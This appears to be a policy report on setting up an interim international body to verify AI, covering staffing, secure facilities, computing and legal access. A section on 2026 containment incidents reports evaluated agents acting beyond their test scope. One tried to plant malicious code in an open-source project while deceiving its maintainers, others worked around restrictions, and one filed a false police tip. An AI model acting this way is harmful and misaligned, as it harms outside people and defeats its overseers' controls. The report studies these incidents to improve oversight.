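An AI body could copy UNMOVIC's roster more easily than its archive. UNMOVIC's records remained useful because they described factories, purchases and weapons from a known period. Records of old AI models would help with methods and comparisons, but would be less informative about the next model. Training would go out of date faster too. Someone who joined a roster in 2022 and was called up four years later to test agents would have trained before ChatGPT's release. Members would need jobs that kept them up to date, and many of those jobs are with the developers.

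### The AI institutes in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and an annual budget of £66 million. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford between them.

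*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has attracted leading technical specialists even though it pays less than the private sector. It cites an account by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, of how the Commission supported urgent and specialist recruitment for a government priority. Normal civil service rules require open competition, which can take months, and a candidate with an offer from a developer may not wait. Faster hiring helps a body replace staff but does little to keep them when a developer offers more money.

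The institute's leadership has changed quickly. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. The American institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025, little more than a year after its creation. The test-ban secretariat had only four heads between 1997 and early 2026. A new director can keep the technical teams together but may have to rebuild personal relationships with developers. That is a particular risk in the UK because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

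Kelly later joined Anthropic. Moves between institutes and developers are understandable, since both need the same skills, and people who have worked at a developer know how it trains and tests models. But they may own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody mentions the job.

Governments have some experience of managing such conflicts. When the UK appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the institute's predecessor in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the most capable models. An interim body could require the same of its evaluators. It could also bar them for a time from testing a former employer and from joining a company they had tested. Each rule would put off some good candidates, who already have to accept lower pay. A treaty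 body would probably need such rules anyway, because a state whose companies did poorly would look for reasons to question the evaluators' independence.

Evaluators embedded inside a company would need even clearer rules, since they would work beside its staff every day.

### How much of the work AI can do

Staff departures would hurt a testing body less if AI systems could design good evaluations. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

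Models are getting better at these tasks, though. METR described the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design close to an acceptable standard may still not be worth running, but after that much improvement in one year, a body should not base a long-term staffing plan on models staying at this level.

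In its evaluation, Mythos 5 did very well on hard software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task METR saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Designing an evaluation consists largely of such choices, which suggests that the model would be weaker at that work.

AI already does much of the engineering. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task, which was easy to score. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could well be larger.

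Faster engineering shortens only part of an evaluator's work. Let p be the share of the time that goes on engineering and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The job then takes this fraction of its former time:

(1 − p) + p/s

If engineering takes up half the time spent on a job and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the whole job takes about 78% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/1.8). Even if the engineering took no time, the other half of the work would remain. A body with good AI tools could therefore manage with fewer engineers, but it would still need experienced people to choose what to test and interpret the results.

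New evaluators have usually acquired judgment by writing test code, watching it fail and working out why. If AI does this work, they may never get the practice MacKenzie and Spinardi considered essential, so the testing body would have to find another way to train them. It could set aside time for new staff to read transcripts of failed runs by hand, score them independently and compare their conclusions with those of experienced colleagues. This would look inefficient in the short term, and a body under pressure to test the next model would be tempted to drop it.

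The most capable AI assistants also come from the companies the body would inspect. If evaluators used a developer's online service to write secret test items, the items would pass through that developer's computers. The body would need contractual protection or a model it could run on its own machines.

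## Secure facilities and computing

Besides secure computing, an AI testing body may need a place to handle classified material. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests, which private evaluators usually can't.

A secure testing site has six main parts. It needs a building, areas inside it that only staff with security clearance may enter, and a network that is cut off from the internet or connected to it at a few controlled points. It also needs computing hardware to run the tests, containment software to limit what a model under test can reach and monitor what it does, and a store for test items, results and transcripts.

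### Parts and service lives

| Part | What ends its usefulness | Rough service life |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Decay, or too little space, power or cooling | 50 years for the structure |
| Cleared staff areas | Alterations, or missed security reviews | Decades, with reviews |
| Isolated network | Outdated equipment | About 5 years |
| Computing hardware | Newer chips that do the same work more cheaply | About 5 years |
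| Containment software | Models that act in ways its designers did not expect | Months, or one generation of models |
| Records store | Obsolete storage media or missing details | Indefinite, if staff keep copying it |

The building figure is the design life for ordinary buildings in EN 1990, the European standard on structural design. The hardware figure comes from Amazon's annual report for 2024. The company cut the accounting life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five because of the pace of change in AI, though machines often run for longer than that. The other entries are rough judgements, and the one for containment software is based on the incidents of 2026.

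A secure building's walls, locks and alarms keep out intruders and eavesdroppers equally well whichever AI model is on the servers. Accreditation, the official approval to handle classified material in a particular place, depends on those features and on how staff behave, so a new model is no reason to withdraw it. The building is more likely to run short of power or cooling. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which many older computer rooms cannot provide.

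These lifetimes determine where the renewal money goes. If a building costs B and lasts 50 years, and its hardware costs H and lasts five, then:

annual renewal = B/50 + H/5

If a body spends £20 million on its building and another £20 million on hardware, it needs £0.4 million a year to replace the building and £4 million a year to replace the hardware. Hardware makes up 91% of that annual total. These figures exclude routine upkeep and staff. A body that set nothing aside for replacements, as the test-ban founders did in 1997, would run short of money within about five years.

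### The Technology Support and Training Centre

The test-ban Commission's Technology Support and Training Centre, at Seibersdorf in Lower Austria, already keeps the same building while the equipment in it changes. According to CTBTO, staff there store, maintain and test equipment for the monitoring stations, the data centre and on-site inspections, and also hold courses and exercises. They keep some of this equipment ready for rapid use in future inspections.

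The centre has about 3,500 square metres of offices, workshops, stores and training rooms, according to CTBTO's *Minutes of the Site Visit and Extension of the Submission Deadline* (2026). In August 2026 the Commission was looking for a contractor to maintain its electrical, heating, plumbing and fire protection systems for three years, with two optional years after that. The contractor would have to respond to urgent requests within 24 hours and finish at least 95% of maintenance on schedule. This ordinary building work changes little when a new generation of seismometers arrives.

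Equipment moves through the building all the time. CTBTO's *Request for Quotation No. 2026-0006/DRIGA* (2026) invited quotes for custom server cases to be delivered to the centre. The cases are for the system that manages geographic information during an inspection. In 2025 the logistics unit that runs the centre handled 381 shipments, and CTBTO reports that 350 of them went to 63 countries that host monitoring stations.

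The Commission also checks sensors before it sends them to remote places, where a faulty one would be expensive to replace. CTBTO's *New infrasound and seismic test bed and training facility unveiled* describes a test bed with two boreholes, a pier for seismometers and a system that reduces wind noise. Station operators also train there, so their mistakes don't affect the monitoring network.

An AI body could likewise combine storage, testing and training. Evaluators could run the same test on old and new hardware to check that the new equipment had not changed the result, and new staff could practise on models that no longer pose much risk. Secrecy would make the site harder to run. Companies bidding for the maintenance contract at Seibersdorf could take photographs and measurements under escort. A site that held hazardous test data or a company's models could hardly allow this, and would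 probably need contractors with security clearance.

### Public computing

The UK institute expected from the start to need secure computing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its 2023 founding document, gives an example of a tool it might provide: secure methods for fine-tuning models (training them further) on sensitive data. The government also promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol. The full machine opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which were a generation behind those Nvidia had announced in March 2024. On its website, the institute mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no amounts.

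The government expects to outgrow this hardware well before it wears out. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) set a target of expanding the public AI computing network at least twentyfold by 2030. If the government meets it, the machines of 2025 will then supply at most about 5% of the network's capacity.

Old chips can still be useful for testing, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. The minimum number of chips depends on memory:

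chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter) / memory per chip

Parameters, also called weights, are the learned numbers that make up a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each GH200 chip in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips, about 0.2% of the machine, could hold the model, though running it would take somewhat more. An ageing public computer could therefore keep running large models for years, but more slowly than a new one and with more electricity per test. Demand for computing is also rising, because tests that give agents little computing understate what they can do.

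The calculation applies only to models whose weights the institute holds, such as open models, which anyone can download. Developers of closed models normally keep the weights and let evaluators send queries over a network. The institute's machines then run the test environment, and the developer's chips run the model.

### Containment and the incidents of 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the clearest containment failure at a public institute. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive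 its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve legitimately, although agents went out of scope in other runs too.

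The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring picked up the behaviour three days after it began on 25 July.

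Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. If he is right, the arrangement was unsafe from the start. But the institute had used similar arrangements before and had never seen such behaviour so clearly. The weakness was probably there all along, and did little harm until models became capable and persistent enough to exploit it. Whether the arrangement was always unsafe or became unsafe as models improved, a verification body would have to replace it at that point.

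The institute stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its evaluations, about nine weeks after the incident. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would have grown by about half in that time. By 12 October, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

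Anthropic's tests had similar problems. Anthropic investigated four incidents in cyber evaluations that one outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

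Not all of these cases happened because models became more capable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The four earlier incidents began with a human mistake, so containment can fail because someone sets it up badly as well as because models improve. Either kind of failure is more serious with a better model, which can do more once it has access.

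Suspending internet access also makes tests less realistic. A real attacker would have the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators could give the model stored copies of websites, but these would go out of date and the model might recognise them as artificial. UK AISI kept some access under finer controls and now requires staff to justify it each time.

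Large test programmes make even rare failures likely. If each run has a probability p of going out of scope, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 1,000 probability of misbehaving in each run, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 1,000 runs is 63%. Better-behaved models would lower that probability, but a verifier cannot know it in advance for a new model. UK AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. When UK AISI replayed the July scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked.

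*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, likewise advises testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, issuing credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. This general advice should outlast any particular containment software. An interim body could go further and approve each test environment only for named models, so that the approval lapses when a stronger model arrives.

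The records store was the part of the site that remained most useful in these incidents. UK AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the original four.

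### Testing at the verifier's site or the developer's

A verifier can test a closed model from its own facility by sending queries to the developer's servers. It then has to trust that the developer is supplying the model it releases to customers. The test items pass through the developer's computers, so the verifier also has to trust the developer not to train on them. The developer reveals relatively little. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risk of model theft through queries as medium, because someone could train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers.

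If the developer hands over the weights, the verifier can keep its test items private and control the test conditions. But the developer has to trust the verifier's security, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals. They cite LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023. The full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and nobody can recall copies after a leak like that. A verifier that held weights from several companies would also be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

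If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the weights don't have to be moved. Evaluators can study the model's internal workings there, which probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk. They can also learn things that no test of a finished model would show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. However, evaluators have to trust computers and logs that the developer controls. The developer's staff may be able to see the evaluators' secret test items, and the evaluators will learn the developer's trade secrets.

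A verifier that runs its own facility needs a building, cleared staff and new hardware every few years, but one facility can serve every developer. Working at developers' sites requires little construction, but the verifier has to negotiate terms, place staff and pass security checks at each company.

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer, including secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that hide the weights even from the people using them) and environments that prevent data export. Most procedural and contractual controls are a joint responsibility, and evaluators have sole responsibility for none. This division makes sense for protecting a company's property, but a verifier that relied on these controls would own no technical protection and would have to accept the developer's word that the system recorded everything. The framework, which Google supported,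 covers private evaluators of closed models, so it leaves open what a government or treaty body should control.

If AI changed so much that today's tests and chips became useless, a verifier with its own facility would still have the building, the cleared areas and the records. It could install new hardware and invite different companies. It might outgrow the building, as the chemical weapons inspectorate outgrew its first laboratory. A verifier that had worked only at developers' sites would have experienced staff and written procedures but few physical assets, and its records might belong to the companies unless the access agreements gave it copies. If a company with which it had no agreement took the lead in AI, the verifier would have to negotiate access.

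An interim body has good reason to own a small site for its test items, transcripts and classified work, even if it examines the most sensitive models on the developers' premises with their permission. It would not need to buy enough chips to run every leading model.

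## Legal authority and habits of access

Evaluators who work on a developer's premises need the developer's permission, and so do public institutes that query its models remotely. Developers may give notice of a new model, let testers in, share data, agree on what stays secret and allow publication of the findings. Any of these can begin as a favour. Some come to be expected and are then hard for developers to withdraw, but others can end suddenly.

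### When a habit becomes a right

In international law, repeated practice among states becomes binding custom only if the states follow it because they believe they are obliged to. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test in 1960 to a dispute between Portugal and India. For more than 125 years, people had crossed Indian territory to reach two Portuguese enclaves. The court found that civilians, civil officials and ordinary goods had a right to cross because the rulers of India had consistently let them through. Portuguese troops had no such right because, although they had often crossed too, they had needed permission each time. Even the civilians' right was subject to Indian control, and the court held that India did not breach its obligations by stopping passage during unrest in 1954.

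The number of visits therefore matters less than whether the visitor still has to ask permission. Testers who need a new invitation from the developer for each model are in the same position as the Portuguese troops.

Stations in the test-ban network have sent their readings to Vienna for more than 20 years, but whether they are obliged to is open to dispute. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian naval test site released radioactive material, several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped transmitting. Their operators reported communication problems, and two of the stations soon resumed and sent the missing data. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over such data was voluntary, which was hard to refute because the treaty was not in force.

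Repetition carries even less legal weight between a company and an outside evaluator. A company that has given testers access ten times generally has no legal duty to do so again unless a contract or statute creates one. Regular access can still create a public expectation that makes refusal embarrassing, if outsiders know the access is regular.

### Facility agreements

The test-ban Commission has spent three decades seeking written agreements on access with its host states. According to CTBTO, 42 of the 89 host states had a facility agreement or arrangement in force at the end of 2025, including Indonesia, whose agreement took effect that year. Eight more had signed one. About 1.5 a year have come into force on average since 1996. At that pace, the other 47 states would need about three more decades, and probably longer if the most willing states agreed first.

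The network ran without the missing agreements because the Commission could exchange letters with a government to allow a site survey, and could pay a local institution, such as an observatory, to operate a station under contract. The institution's own technicians need no special legal status to enter the station. At the end of 2025, the Commission had certified 91% of the planned stations, although only 47% of the host states had an agreement in force.

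It also sent equipment to hosts that had no agreement in force. In 2025 it shipped to 63 host countries, so at least 21 had no agreement.

Customs officers in such a country may charge duty on a spare part or hold it until someone obtains an exemption. A primary seismic station must deliver 98% of its data, so it can lose only about seven days of data a year. If the station can't run without the part, a week's delay at customs uses up the year's allowance. CTBTO also urges states to implement the agreements they have signed, since an exemption is of little use if the customs office doesn't apply it.

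The agreements also recognise the Commission's immunities, which normally protect an international organisation's property and official work from local courts. Without them, a contractor's claim or a tax demand could tie up equipment in a national court, and visiting engineers might lack the protection that officials of such organisations usually have. CTBTO says it needs these privileges and immunities to function. Judging by the network's record, a body can probably build without them, but at greater cost and risk.

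An interim AI body could likewise start work before it had signed every agreement it wanted, but it would face more resistance because an evaluator inside an AI company collects evidence about that company. Hosting a monitoring station usually exposes little about the host country, since most of what the station records comes from elsewhere.

### What the AI institutes can require

| Tester | Basis of access in late 2026 | Power to compel access |
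|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers' cooperation | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements | None under those agreements |
| European Commission | The EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | None |

The British institute has worked without legal powers, yet by April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026). But its access has been uneven from early on. In 2024, a parliamentary committee was concerned that some developers had not provided the pre-release access they had agreed to at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Computer Weekly reported.

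The government has made it harder for outsiders to notice such lapses. When asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from four named developers, a minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government may have good security reasons for withholding this information, but doing so lets a developer stop sharing models without much public embarrassment, which makes sharing less likely to become an expectation.

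In September 2026 the White House interrupted the institute's access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

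The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even in that short time, a developer could release a model before the British institute had a chance to test it. The institute lost access through no fault of its own and had no legal way to restore it.

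*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the White House had already been deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A verifier may therefore need consent from both the developer and the developer's home government.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI law. The committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, had reached a similar conclusion in July. It wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions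 for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. A minister answered that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital regulator checking a diagnostic tool, but it gives nobody a right to examine a general-purpose model before its release.

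Even a British statute would have limits. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might then face a British order to share the model and an American request not to. An agreement between the two governments would resolve that conflict better than a statute. The committee is also gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

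The American institute has also relied on agreements. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Other countries can hardly base a common practice on the framework without seeing its terms.

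The EU has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can do so to investigate EU-wide risks, or to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, through a query interface or other technical means.

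A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it applies to the largest developers. The powers are only four months old. It is also unclear how far they apply before a model goes on the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage.

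### METR's terms at Anthropic

Contracts can give evaluators more access than any of these institutes gets by law. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, some of which was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

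Two sets of terms from the same autumn show how publication works in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms and saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its later assessment of AI research at the company, but redacted most of the key evidence.

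Anthropic had more power over the first review but used less of it, probably because the reviewers had seen much less that it would want to hide. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is, because if evaluators receive only harmless documents, there will be nothing to redact.

Anthropic told METR that it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This weakens the published result, because other specialists might have interpreted the evidence differently but cannot check it.

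The terms did leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that lets a reviewer publish such a finding gives up more than one that allows only praise, and each such report makes a later veto harder to explain.

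The open letter of 18 September 2026 from the AI Evaluator Forum tries to turn arrangements of this kind into a standard. Besides independence and editorial control, the signatories ask for:

- several evaluation organisations at each company, free to publish their disagreements
- direct communication with the company's board
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding
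- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The letter would change redaction the least. It would allow redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests, including intellectual property, security and public safety. Information that could speed up a competitor might well qualify as intellectual property. A company could therefore accept the letter's terms and still remove most of the evidence.

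A verification body could show the full evidence to cleared experts from its member states and publish only the conclusions. The IAEA also keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential. But some of the cleared experts would come from countries with competing AI companies, so developers would object to the experts other governments most wanted to send. The body would have to decide who may read which evidence before its first inspection, when nobody yet knows whose secrets are at risk.

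The signatories want conditions like theirs standardised, codified and enforced. They point to AEF-1, written terms that some evaluators have begun to use. If several companies sign the same terms, a company that refuses will at least have to explain why. An interim body could adopt such terms as a first draft, much as the test-ban Commission took over software from the trials.

### Fixed duties and replaceable annexes

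A legal right of access stays useful longer if it does not name a particular test. Lawmakers can put a lasting duty in the main text and the technical details in an annex that is easier to replace. The test-ban treaty and the EU AI Act both do this.

An ordinary amendment to the test-ban treaty requires a conference, where a majority of all member states must vote in favour and none against. All the states that voted for it must then ratify it. Under Article VII, a simpler procedure covers administrative and technical changes to parts of the protocol, including the list of stations and the measurements used to screen events. It has four steps:

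1. A state sends its proposal to the organisation's Director-General, who evaluates the possible consequences within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends adoption, the change passes unless a member state objects within 90 days. An objection sends it to the full conference.
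4. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the states.

States can use the simple procedure to move a station or change how many stations use an existing technology, if the states directly affected agree. The negotiators required an ordinary amendment, which is harder to pass, for adding a new monitoring technology or changing the rules for on-site inspections. Those rules govern what inspectors may enter and see.

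The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it just above the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

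| | Test-ban treaty | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting duty | Carry out no nuclear explosions and accept verification | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| Replaceable part | Station list and screening measurements | Computing threshold and code of practice |
| Who can block a quick change | Any member state, pending a conference vote | Parliament or Council |
| Time once someone has proposed the text | About a year | Three to six months |

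Taking a year to change a list of AI tests would be too slow. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold while an unopposed change went through the test-ban procedure. They would grow by nearly 80% during the EU procedure's three months, and the Commission needs time before that to draft the text. Even the EU procedure is better suited to thresholds and broad categories of test than to individual benchmarks.

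The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The required testing therefore changes as methods improve, without an amendment, but companies and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. Providers can follow it to show they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Officials and companies can therefore revise the methods in the code without reopening the law.

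The test-ban treaty's simple procedure for changes cannot be used until the treaty is in force, because the member states, Executive Council and conference it depends on will not exist until then. Thirty years after the negotiators drew up the station list, the Commission can only prepare changes for the future conference to approve. It has had more freedom with station requirements, because these are in its own specifications and draft manuals. Founders of an interim AI body should give it a provisional way to change its annexes from the first day, or put test methods in documents it controls.

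### Export limits on computers in the 1990s

US export controls show how a number in a rule can become outdated even when officials are free to change it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of fast computers that could help other countries design weapons or break codes. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1995, it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and its limits were lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

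| Announced | Civilian limit without a licence, tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose by a factor of 27 in just over six years, or one doubling every 16 months on average. But the government left the first figure in place for almost four years and then announced five increases in 30 months. Meanwhile ordinary computers caught up. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to come under some of the controls, and Apple used this in its advertising.

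Congress had slowed the process. A 1997 law required exporters to give notice before sending computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and made the President wait 180 days after telling Congress of a change to that level before putting it into effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The delay gave legislators time to examine each increase, but meanwhile the government had to enforce a figure known to be out of date.

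Raising the MTOPS limit could not fix the measure's main flaw, which was that buyers could link smaller machines to exceed the limit. Thirty machines of 6,500 MTOPS each would in theory provide 195,000 MTOPS, more than the 2002 limit. Slow connections would reduce the useful speed, but they did not close this gap in the rule. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the measure on these grounds in 2000. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

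Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, who studied the controls in the 1990s, proposed a test for whether a limit made sense. The limit should be above the speed that foreign buyers could easily obtain and below the speed that the most important military applications required. As ordinary computers improve, the lower bound rises. Once it passes the upper bound, no limit can both be enforceable and prevent those applications.

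The EU's computing threshold can become outdated in two ways. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed it, including some that are no longer especially capable. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, and a model with that ability would fall well below the threshold.

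The EU AI Act allows for this better than the export rules did. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark performance and number of users, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the group. An interim AI body could add an expiry date to every numerical limit it adopts, so that the limit lapses unless someone reviews and renews it. Officials would then need a reason to keep an old figure as well as to change it. A deadlocked body might lose the limit altogether, but falling back to the previous figure for a few months could reduce that risk.

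### Voluntary access and compulsion

Many people who work with AI developers doubt that legal compulsion would improve testing. A company that wants an evaluation to succeed can explain odd results, fix a broken connection and let its researchers talk openly. A company that is compelled to cooperate might supply only the minimum and send every question through its lawyers. Developers also know far more about their models than any inspector does, so an inspector can easily fail to ask for the right thing.

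METR's work at Anthropic supports this view, since no public authority has announced getting similar employee-like access through legal powers. The British institute's record of testing more than 30 models also supports it. But neither case shows what compulsion would have achieved, because no public body has used such powers over leading models for long. Some companies may also be cooperating because they hope to avoid stricter laws.

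The argument is weaker for verifying an agreement than for research, because a verifier needs access to every party. If five developers each consent to testing 90% of the time, and decide independently, all five consent only 59% of the time. In practice, developers may refuse at the same time, as happened when one White House request covered two companies. A developer with something to hide also has the most reason to refuse, so the missing tests are likely to be the important ones.

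Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may soften their findings to keep it. Access also gives them no power over what the company does next. In a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. Under the current arrangement, the company alone decides whether any remaining weaknesses justify a delay.

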